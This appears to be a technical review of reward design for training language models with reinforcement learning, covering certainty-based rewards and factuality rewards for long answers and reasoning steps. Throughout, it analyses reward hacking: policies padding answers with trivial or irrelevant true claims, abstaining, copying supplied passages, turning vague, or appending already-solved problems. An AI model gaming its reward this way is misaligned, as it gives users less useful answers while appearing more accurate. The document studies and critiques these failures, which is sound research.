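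The majority-vote reward ignores length and wording, so the easiest way to earn it is for all the rollouts to a prompt to give the same answer. This behavior takes longer to develop. Of the five rewards, majority vote and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within the first pass.

A policy can also learn to exploit self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues scored rollouts with a frozen copy of the original model, and after about 100 updates the policy learned to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised the average certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear in the standard version of Intuitor, where the current policy scores the rollouts. They take this as evidence that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents exploitation.

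That is too strong a conclusion. With their original settings, after solving the given problem, the 7B model went on to an unrelated one more and more often as training progressed, even though it was scoring itself. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more responses to stabilise training. Their main runs also made only one pass through the 7,500 problems in MATH, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run went through roughly 68,000 before it collapsed.

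### Where certainty rewards were stable

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of training a policy on self-certainty: GRPO and direct optimisation, which uses negative self-certainty as the loss. Direct optimisation raised accuracy briefly and then collapsed, while GRPO remained stable. A likely reason is that GRPO treats each score as a fixed number and can only make some sampled texts more likely than others. Direct optimisation can also raise the score by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero, without changing what the policy writes.

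Some evidence suggests that self-certainty remained informative after Intuitor training. On MATH500, correct answers had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and the separation was clearer than after training with correctness rewards. However, self-certainty rose overall under both methods, and it can rank correct answers above wrong ones even when the level of confidence is inaccurate.

He and colleagues found that training on small datasets avoids collapse. They ran 600 updates on subsets of DAPO-17k with the majority vote as the reward. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. After training on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value after training on 512. They suggest that the policy memorises a few answers without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

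This suits test-time training, in which the policy trains on the unlabelled test questions. Training on the 40 AMC 23 problems improved accuracy there and on the AIME 2024 competition, with no collapse. TTRL produced a larger gain. After 100 passes through the 30 AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 68.1% of them correctly on average, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote among 1,024 samples from the untrained model. Reinforcing the initial majority answers could not have raised accuracy above 50.8%, so training must have changed some wrong majority answers to right ones. Evidently, updates on one problem can improve answers to another as well as worsen them.

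Even the correctness of the training answers mattered less than one would expect. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. Soon every majority answer in training was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 23 still improved. The policy cannot have learned to be more accurate from the answers it was rewarded for. One explanation they cite for early gains is that the policy learns the right output format, which would fit the strong results of untrained models given five examples in the prompt.

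Instead of rewarding certainty, He and colleagues had the policy check its own answers and used its verdicts as the reward. The task, combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, is hard to solve but easy to verify. Accuracy rose further than with average log-probability as the reward. The policy started to exploit its own verdicts around step 200, but the verdicts then became more reliable again. Self-checking worked with only one of two checking prompts for the 1.7B base model, but with both for the instruction-trained version.

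### Growing certainty under a correctness reward

A policy can become more certain of its errors even when training rewards only correct answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, tracked entropy at what they call critical tokens, the 5% to 10% of tokens where the policy is relatively uncertain and training has noticeably changed its probabilities. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 for both correct and wrong rollouts. It fell for both, but faster for the wrong ones, and by late training the policy was more certain at the critical tokens of its wrong rollouts than at those of its correct ones.

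They call this hallucinated certainty and attribute it to the binary reward, which doesn't depend on how a rollout reached its answer. Selection may also contribute. If training first corrects the errors the policy makes with low confidence, a growing share of the remaining errors will be high-confidence ones.

Their remedy, ISPO, adds a term to the reward that depends on correctness. A correct rollout earns the average log-probability of its critical tokens, which encourages certainty. A wrong rollout earns the average of

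αH − b max(0, τ − H),

where H is the entropy at a critical token and α, b and τ are positive constants. With τ = 1, a wrong rollout whose critical tokens all have an entropy of 0.2 pays a penalty of 0.8b, while one at 1.5 pays none. The weight on this term has to be small. A log-probability is never above 0, so on this term alone an uncertain wrong rollout always outscores a correct one, and only the correctness reward keeps the order right.

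ISPO's second addition measures how much the written reasoning raises the probability of the answer, and counts this in favour of correct rollouts and against wrong ones. With both additions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO and 51.3% for the best competing method with a complete set of results. Chen, Shen and colleagues took the competing methods' figures from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the lead.

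## Factuality rewards for long answers

A correctness reward marks a whole answer as right or wrong. A biography or an explanation may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, and training on mathematics does not seem to make such long answers more reliable. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The share of statements with supporting evidence was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B. A reward for long answers has to combine the verdicts on many statements into one number, and the formula affects whether the policy learns to drop its false statements, write less or change the subject.

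### Scoring one answer

Suppose a prompt asks about the town library and a rollout reads: "The library opened in 1911. Its architect, Anna Holt, also designed the town hall, and it holds 40,000 books." Scoring it takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one thing.
2. A search engine or another retriever looks for passages about each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
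4. A formula combines the verdicts.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1911 | A local history page gives the year | Supported |
| Anna Holt designed the library | The same page names her | Supported |
| Anna Holt designed the town hall | The council's website names her | Supported |
| The library holds 40,000 books | No page gives a number | Not supported |

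The usual formula is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, so an answer with three supported claims out of four scores 3/4. FActScore introduced this procedure for biographies in 2023. VeriScore, a later version, extracts only verifiable claims, uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them, and searches the web for evidence.

The first step, extracting claims, is often inconsistent. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The original VeriScore was also slow, taking about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had to run the extraction, searches and checks in parallel on 32 GPUs to bring this below five seconds.

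### What factual precision pays for

An answer with 18 true claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.9, while an answer whose only claim is true has a precision of 1. Precision is undefined (0/0) for an answer with no claims, so the designer has to choose a value for it.

Suppose an answer has N claims, of which S are true, and the policy adds another that is true with probability q. Expected precision changes from S/N to (S + q)/(N + 1), which is an improvement only if q > S/N. The new claim must therefore be more reliable than the average existing claim. By the same reasoning, removing any claim less reliable than the average raises expected precision.

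| Answer | Precision | S/(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 true claims out of 20 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| The same, plus a claim that is 85% likely to be true | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| The same 20, plus ten trivial truths | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| One true claim | 1 | 0.500 |
| No claims | undefined | 0 |

Under a precision reward, the threshold for including a claim rises as the answer improves, whereas a fixed penalty for wrong answers keeps it where the designer set it. If a policy has ten claims that are each 95% likely to be correct and ten that are each 85% likely, dropping the second ten raises its expected precision from 0.90 to 0.95. It can then keep dropping the weakest remaining claim until only the surest is left. Most readers would want the 85% claims. Precision also rewards trivial claims, which are less useful to them. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden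 is a human" ten times and achieves perfect precision. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

The last column of the table adds 1 to the denominator, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with no claims then scores 0, and the answer with one true claim loses its advantage. The threshold for adding a claim becomes S/(N + 1), which is only slightly lower than before for a long answer, and trivial claims still raise the score.

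*FARCA* (2026), which scores the facts in a model's reasoning rather than in its answer, also gives 0 when there are no claims. This choice can greatly affect evaluation results. Amatya and colleagues give answers without claims a precision of 0, and a model that had learned to answer in a few words scored 10% on a set of fact-seeking instructions. It would have scored 78% if they had excluded those answers.

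A sum avoids the division. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each claim 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, subtracts a fixed amount ε, and adds up the results. An extra claim then raises the expected reward if q > ε, however accurate the rest of the answer is, and an answer with no claims scores 0 without a special rule. With ε = 0.5, the 85% claim adds 0.35 on average. But every trivially true claim adds 0.5, even the hundredth, so a sum needs some other defence against padding.

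### Early preference training

Researchers first used these scores to choose training examples rather than as a reward during training. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled answers from a model, scored them with FActScore and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. According to *EvidenceRL* (2026), this worked better than training on human preferences.

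The preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so they gradually become less like the answers it writes. More accurate answers also tend to be shorter, so a model can learn to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues guard against this in their own DPO comparison by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by at most 10%.

### Precision, detail and relevance

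Their main method scores fresh rollouts throughout training. A rollout that breaks the required format of reasoning followed by an answer earns −1. Any other rollout earns

R = S/(N + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

The first term is precision with the adjusted denominator. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims, with diminishing returns. In the third, J is 1 if the untrained model judges the answer better than its own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise.

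They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that Llama 4 wrote in the style of real chatbot prompts and fact-seeking test questions. For each of 3,000 questions, the model generated ten responses, and they used the one with the highest precision for supervised training. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, with four rollouts per question and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

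For evaluation they used the original VeriScore, with different models for extraction and checking, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the untrained model's. The results are averages over the six test sets:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0% |
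| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| Precision reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward did not make answers less detailed, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that such rewards tend to. This may be because the untrained model's precision was 45%, so under the rule for adding claims, almost any safe statement raised the score. Some of the added facts were less relevant to the question, and the win rate fell to 43.5%.

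Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures and reduced the win rate further, to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were correct but irrelevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and did so accurately and at length.

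The detail term seems too small to have caused all of that change directly. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds nearly 0.05. Some of the difference between the two runs may be due to chance.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision 1.6 points lower than under the precision reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, with λ = 0, as their main model. Its largest gain was on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims per question from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1%. I suspect padding accounts for part of the increase in supported claims, because an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have known twelve more relevant facts per question before this training.

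Training had a better effect on an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The untrained model invented a founder and an annual number of emergency visits. The trained model left both out but still described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city.

### Can the relevance term stop padding?

With a relevance weight of 0.1, beating the untrained model adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. This bonus can determine which rollout scores higher when their accuracy is about equal, which may be common within a group of four. It is too small to do so when one rollout avoids the question altogether.

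Amatya and colleagues trained a model on the reward without its relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it knew nothing about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term. A real biography with 12 supported claims out of 25 would score 12/26, or 0.46, and winning the comparison would raise that only to 0.56.

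They call true but irrelevant claims "filler", and found that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, even when the reward includes the relevance term. But they did not show that training had made filler more common. Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produce long answers. The filler counts are also probably too high, because two human annotators checked the claims that the automatic filter had removed as irrelevant and, among the claims on which they agreed, judged only 55% to be irrelevant.

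An attempt to reproduce the published gains found little improvement. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on fact-seeking instructions, while the number of supported claims fell on both. This is weak evidence against the method, since the run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and updated only a small set of added weights. The reward barely rose during training, so the policy had hardly begun to optimise it.

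### One point for an answer without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much simpler reward, binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). A verifier reads the whole answer with retrieved passages and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 otherwise. Skipping claim extraction made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

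The rule they use is more lenient than their description of it, in which an answer earns a reward of 1 only if it is entirely correct. Under the verifier's instructions, missing information is not an error, and a statement absent from the passages is acceptable if nothing contradicts it. In the library example, the figure of 40,000 books would pass and the answer would earn 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models, on real user prompts that call for facts. For each prompt, they used the known response as a search query and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, received the eight most relevant passages from those pages. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and a penalty for drifting from the original model, usually for 2,000 steps.

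In the table below, the hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims without support. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to abstain. AlpacaEval compares replies to general instructions, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Qwen3-8B trained with | Hallucination, long | Hallucination, short | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
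|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised training | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality ratings from a judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that binary RAR reduced the hallucination rate on long answers by 39.3%. VeriScore reduced it by nearly as much, so the main advantages of binary RAR are on short answers and AlpacaEval. The gap on long answers was wider for the smaller model, whose rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

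The AlpacaEval comparison may be unfair to VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the VeriScore reward as the percentage of correct claims and don't mention a relevance term. That version also lost comparisons in work by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses both methods as baselines, includes the detail and relevance terms to prevent degenerate answers. A comparison that included those terms would be more informative.

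The stopping rule also helps explain the retained skills. Chen, Asai and colleagues ended training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any skill test, so a large loss was unlikely to appear in the results. The VeriScore model still lost 23% on AlpacaEval, even though they stopped its training early.

### Why the model learned to abstain

An "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. After training, the 8B model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test covering well-known and lesser-known subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. When it did answer a PopQA question, it was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA the same share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

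Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA. The abstract gives these drops as percentages, but the relative reductions are larger, at 62% and 43%. The reported rates imply that correct answers fell by only about 2 points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA, so the answers the model stopped giving would mostly have been wrong. The model also retained its knowledge. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 20.2% and 48.2% before training.

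The reward alone would lead to much more abstention. If answering earns p on average and abstaining always earns 1, the best policy is to abstain whenever there is any doubt. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the drift penalty with preserving correct answers, but it should be too weak to do so at the strength they used for the 8B model. If the original model abstains on a question 1% of the time, the penalty for switching to constant abstention is 0.001 × log 100, or about 0.005, so abstaining is better unless the answer is at least 99.5% certain to be correct.

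The trained model still answered 45% of PopQA questions and got most of those wrong. Training evidently ended long before the policy reached its optimum, and I expect a longer run would produce more refusals.

### All or nothing

Binary RAR also gives a strong incentive to write less. If each claim in an answer is true with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, all the claims are true with these probabilities:

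| Claims in the answer | Expected precision | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 36% |

An extra claim multiplies the chance of success by q, so it can never raise the expected reward. In practice, the penalty for adding claims is smaller because errors often occur together, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name, and because the verifier misses some errors. If the verifier catches only half of the false claims, the 20-claim answer passes 60% of the time.

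Before training, the 8B model's biographies contained an average of 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, they contained 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. Nearly all of the reduction was in false claims, even though the reward did not indicate which claims were wrong. On AlpacaEval, the model's answers also became shorter without losing more comparisons.

In a separate test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a drift penalty of strength 0.001, the policy exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. They used the stronger penalty for the 4B model and the weaker one for the 8B model, so the test was presumably on the 4B model. If so, a suitable strength depends on the model.

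They expect an all-or-nothing reward to lead to less reward hacking than a continuous score because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. This reasoning holds at least for padding, which cannot make up for an error under a binary reward. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, adding ten trivial truths raises its precision from 0.90 to 0.95, but its binary reward remains 0.

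But a binary score is not sufficient by itself. They tried three intermediate designs, and the policy's general answers got worse with each:

- VeriScore with a cut-off at 0.5, which gives 1 or 0 but was still sensitive to writing style
- the share of claims that no passage contradicts, which the policy raised with correct but less relevant statements
- a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier, which favoured certain styles

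In the first two designs, padding can still push an answer over the cut-off or raise its share. Binary RAR removes that benefit, but it does not reward relevance either. The reply about garden designers in general and a careful biography would both earn 1 if they contained no errors. Only the drift penalty would make the biography score higher.

### Copying from the supplied passages

Many systems give the model passages along with the question and ask it to base its answer on them. A common reward is the share of sentences that the passages support, which is factual precision with sentences in place of claims. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can raise this reward by copying from the passages. On one dataset, human annotators had found 12.2% of sentences in the models' own words unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. At those rates,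 raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.95, even if the model's own writing is no more reliable.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, both alone and with two common defences. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Contains the reference answer | Words per answer | Copied text | Refusals | Empty sentences |
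|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |

The drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Binary RAR relies on this kind of penalty to keep answers useful, so the result is a reason for caution. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions.

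Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, pays a sentence only if it passes three tests: the model did not copy it, the question alone does not establish it, and the passages support it. A sentence that fails any test earns 0. One that passes earns

1 − log p / log κ,

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence and κ is the cut-off for counting as supported. If κ were 0.5, a sentence at 0.9 would earn 0.85 and one at 0.55 would earn 0.14.

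They also change how GRPO uses the credit. Normally every sentence receives the advantage of its whole answer, so training reinforces a copied sentence if the answer scores well. They instead compare each sentence with all the sentences the policy sampled for that question. A sentence with no credit has the lowest advantage in its group, so the update never reinforces it.

Across four models and five datasets, training reduced errors among sentences in the models' own words by a median of 38% and increased supported sentences of this kind by 46%. Two language-model judges rated the trained models' answers about equal overall to the untrained models' answers. The other trained models did worse, as the judges preferred none of them to the untrained versions.

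### Rewarding coverage

Precision does not measure whether an answer contains what the reader asked for. To address this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, list the points that a useful answer to each question must or may cover. They found that strict rewards for supported claims improved support and reduced coverage, while rewarding only the listed points did the opposite. If the 85% claim is on the list, the policy can earn reward for keeping it, whereas a precision reward would favor dropping it.

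*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) applies a similar idea to customer support. Human operators' replies serve as the reference, but operators sometimes know things the model cannot look up. The reward therefore measures coverage only on operator claims confirmed by sources available to the model, and it measures precision against the evidence the model retrieved. If coverage included unconfirmed claims, the model would lose reward for omitting facts it could not know, and could regain it only by guessing.

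*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, instead uses a gated penalty for hallucinations.

### When the verifier is wrong

All of these rewards depend on the verifier's verdicts, and a verifier's error rate can differ between the claims it accepts and those it rejects. Two members of Amatya's team checked 300 claims by hand against the retrieved evidence. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the same rates held for the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of its claims would have support, rather than the 35% that VeriScore reported. The sample was not representative, so the 57% is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough to matter.

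For these claims, the evidence was available but the verifier misread it. Other claims are true but have no evidence in the search results, and VeriScore gives them the same label as false ones. The number of such claims depends on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, although its answers had not changed.

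A policy rewarded for claims that a search-based verifier accepts learns to state what is well documented. Suppose a claim about a small town is 95% likely to be true, but the search finds evidence for only half of such claims when they are true. The verifier then accepts the claim 47.5% of the time. If a claim about a capital city is 85% likely to be true and the search always confirms it when it is, the verifier accepts it 85% of the time. A reward for precision therefore favours the claim about the capital, even though it is more likely to be false.

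Looking only for contradictions removes this bias but creates another. A false claim passes if no retrieved page mentions the subject, so invented details about obscure people and places are less likely to be penalized than errors about famous ones. If the library holds 12,000 books and no website gives the number, binary RAR would give the false figure full reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce the risk by choosing pages that are likely to expose errors. The policy does not seem to have exploited the gap much, because the hallucination rate also fell in their evaluation, which counted unsupported claims as false. However, their training prompts excluded subjects with fewer than three usable pages, where I expect the problem to be worst.

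Extraction errors can also reward text that adds no factual claims. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had extracted song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another answer, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 claims in the audit were not claims. A policy could therefore raise its reward by listing titles or repeating itself, without learning any new facts.

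Vague claims are harder to deal with because the verifier correctly accepts them. Suppose the policy assigns a 60% probability to the library having opened in 1911, 90% to between 1905 and 1915, and 99% to the twentieth century. Each version counts as one claim, so every reward in this section favours the last, except one with a suitable list of required points. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this in their VeriScore model, which tended to replace details with high-level statements.

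The definition of hallucination can also favour vague answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instructs an automatic judge not to count a wrong but vague answer as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail. This is a reasonable way to separate two kinds of failure in a benchmark, but a policy trained to minimise hallucinations under this definition could do so by never being specific.

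A model that is uncertain of a statement can stay honest by making it less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes this approach and lets the user choose how much detail to give up for reliability. For the library, a user who accepts 85% confidence should get the ten-year range, and one who accepts 50% should get the year. A reward that teaches this would have to be higher for the year than for the century when both are true, but precision and binary RAR reward both equally.

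## Penalties on reasoning steps and signals from inside the model

Most rewards for long answers score the text that a reader sees. A reasoning model also writes intermediate steps before it answers, and a reward that checks only the answer can teach the model to make false statements in those steps.

### Right answers from false steps

Suppose a training question is whether the town library or the town hall is older. The library opened in 1911 and the town hall in 1924. In one rollout, the model states that the library opened in 1908 and the town hall in 1924, and concludes that the library is older. The answer is correct, so GRPO with a binary reward makes both the answer and the false date more likely.

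Such rollouts are common in small models. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about news articles, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check whether the article supported each sentence. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave supported answers 67% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were free of unsupported sentences. Length explains part of this gap, since a chain of 30 sentences, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported, would be fully supported only 21% of the time. But even when the answer was right, 21% of the reasoning sentences were unsupported. Training this model on correctness alone made its answers better supported but its reasoning less so.

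Nie and colleagues also tried to show that the false steps cause later errors. They had GPT-5.2 write five misleading questions based on each false step and kept the one the model failed most often. The model failed these questions 59% of the time. This is weak evidence of causation, because they did not write comparable questions from true steps. Training on correctness alone reduced failures on these questions to 47%, but almost any change to the model might do so, because they had picked the questions to match the original model's particular mistakes.

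### Scoring each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). Each factual question in their training data comes with passages from Wikipedia, which the policy does not see. A checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence z_j of the reasoning with the passages. The score r(z_j) is 1 if the passages entail the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". A rollout with N sentences earns

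R = R_answer + (1/N) Σ_j r(z_j),

where R_answer is the binary correctness reward.

The scores enter the update twice. First, R determines the rollout's advantage A in the usual way. FSPO then adjusts the sign sentence by sentence. An entailed sentence gets |A|, a contradicted one gets −|A|, and a neutral one keeps A. Here is a group of four rollouts with three sentences each:

| Reasoning | Answer | Average step score | R | A |
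|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library 1911, hall 1924, so the library | Right | 1 | 2 | +1.30 |
| Library 1908, hall 1924, so the library | Right | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.65 |
| Library 1911, hall 1899, so the hall | Wrong | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.97 |
| Library 1930, hall 1924, so the hall | Wrong | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.97 |

Two of these sentences show what each part of the method does:

| Sentence | Correctness only | Step average added | Signs adjusted too |
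|---|---|---|---|
| The false date 1908, in the second rollout | +1.00 | +0.65 | −0.65 |
| The true date 1924, in the fourth rollout | −1.00 | −0.97 | +0.97 |

Adding the average only weakens the reinforcement of the false date. It takes the sign adjustment to reverse it.

The average also penalizes a false sentence less as chains get longer. In a chain of N sentences, one false sentence among true ones lowers the average by 2/N, which is 0.67 for three sentences, 0.10 for 20 and 0.04 for 50. If the second rollout had 19 true sentences around its false date, its reward would be 1.90, and the average alone would give the false date an advantage of +0.96, almost as high as under the binary reward. A policy could therefore reduce the penalty for a false step by surrounding it with safe ones.

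With the sign adjustment, the false date in the longer chain gets −0.96. But the version of GRPO that Li and Ng use also divides each rollout's update by its length, so padding still dilutes the penalty. One sentence in a chain of 20 accounts for about a twentieth of the update instead of a third. The policy doesn't seem to have learned to pad, as its responses stayed about as long as under ordinary GRPO.

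### The variance argument

Li and Ng justify the extra scores with an analysis of the binary reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a correct rollout produces an update v and a wrong one produces none. If the policy is right with probability p, the average update is pv and its variance is p(1 − p)|v|². This variance is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as p does, although Li and Ng call it extremely high when p is small. The standard deviation relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p), does grow as p falls, from 1 at p = 0.5 to about 10 at p = 0.01.

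Rare successes therefore make learning slow and erratic, but that alone doesn't explain why a model would state falsehoods. Li and Ng add that a policy must keep sampling widely to find rare correct answers, which raises the risk of false ones. Training would need this wide sampling to succeed, but Chen, Shen and colleagues saw entropy fall under a correctness reward, meaning the model sampled less widely.

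Li and Ng's third point is that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer receives no update. Step scores help as long as the reasoning varies. When the chance of a correct answer is p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, but FSPO can still favour the rollouts with truer steps. Li and Ng also claim that the update is never zero when a rollout contains an entailed or contradicted sentence, but under their formula, if all eight rollouts are identical, every advantage is 0 and changing its sign has no effect.

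### How well FSPO worked

Li and Ng trained three models on about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives accuracy before and after training. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and HaluEval-QA tests whether the model can pick the true answer from two.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
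| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 65.2% → 89.5% | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2% → 89.4% | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% → 86.2% | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% |

These gains are large, but they include everything the models learned from ordinary training on mathematics. The HaluEval-QA results are also hard to interpret, because all three untrained models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the improvement there probably comes from learning to answer in the required format.

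The comparison with plain GRPO on the same data is more informative. Li and Ng report it as training curves for one model on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. FSPO stays ahead of GRPO on both, and of a version that adds the step average without adjusting signs. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved with up to 2,000 factual questions but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000.

Nie and colleagues tested FSPO again on three small reasoning models, this time with the passages in the prompt. Average accuracy over five question-answering datasets rose by 9 points for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but by about 1 point or less for the two Qwen3 models. The share of answers that the passages supported rose by 3 points for the first model and hardly changed for the others. FSPO's benefit evidently depends a lot on the model and the task.

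### Plus or minus one per sentence

Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, uses the sentence scores directly instead of averaging them. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the rollout gets a reward of −1. If it is right, the answer's tokens get +1, and the tokens in each reasoning sentence get +1 if HHEM-2.1 classifies the sentence as supported by the passages and −1 otherwise. A token's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward over all tokens in the group.

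In the library example, if the sentences are of equal length and the answer tokens are left out, the mean is −0.17. The false date 1908 therefore gets −0.83, and the rest of its chain can affect this value only through the mean. The true date 1924 in the fourth rollout also gets −0.83, because that rollout's answer is wrong. FSPO would have reinforced the true date.

The policy soon learned to earn the sentence reward by restating passages. A restatement earns +1 almost every time, while a new inference that is right with probability q earns only 2q − 1 on average. One model was asked whether *Wild City* or *Codine* had the director who was born earlier. It repeatedly stated who had directed each film and remarked that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both directors' dates of birth but never compared them.

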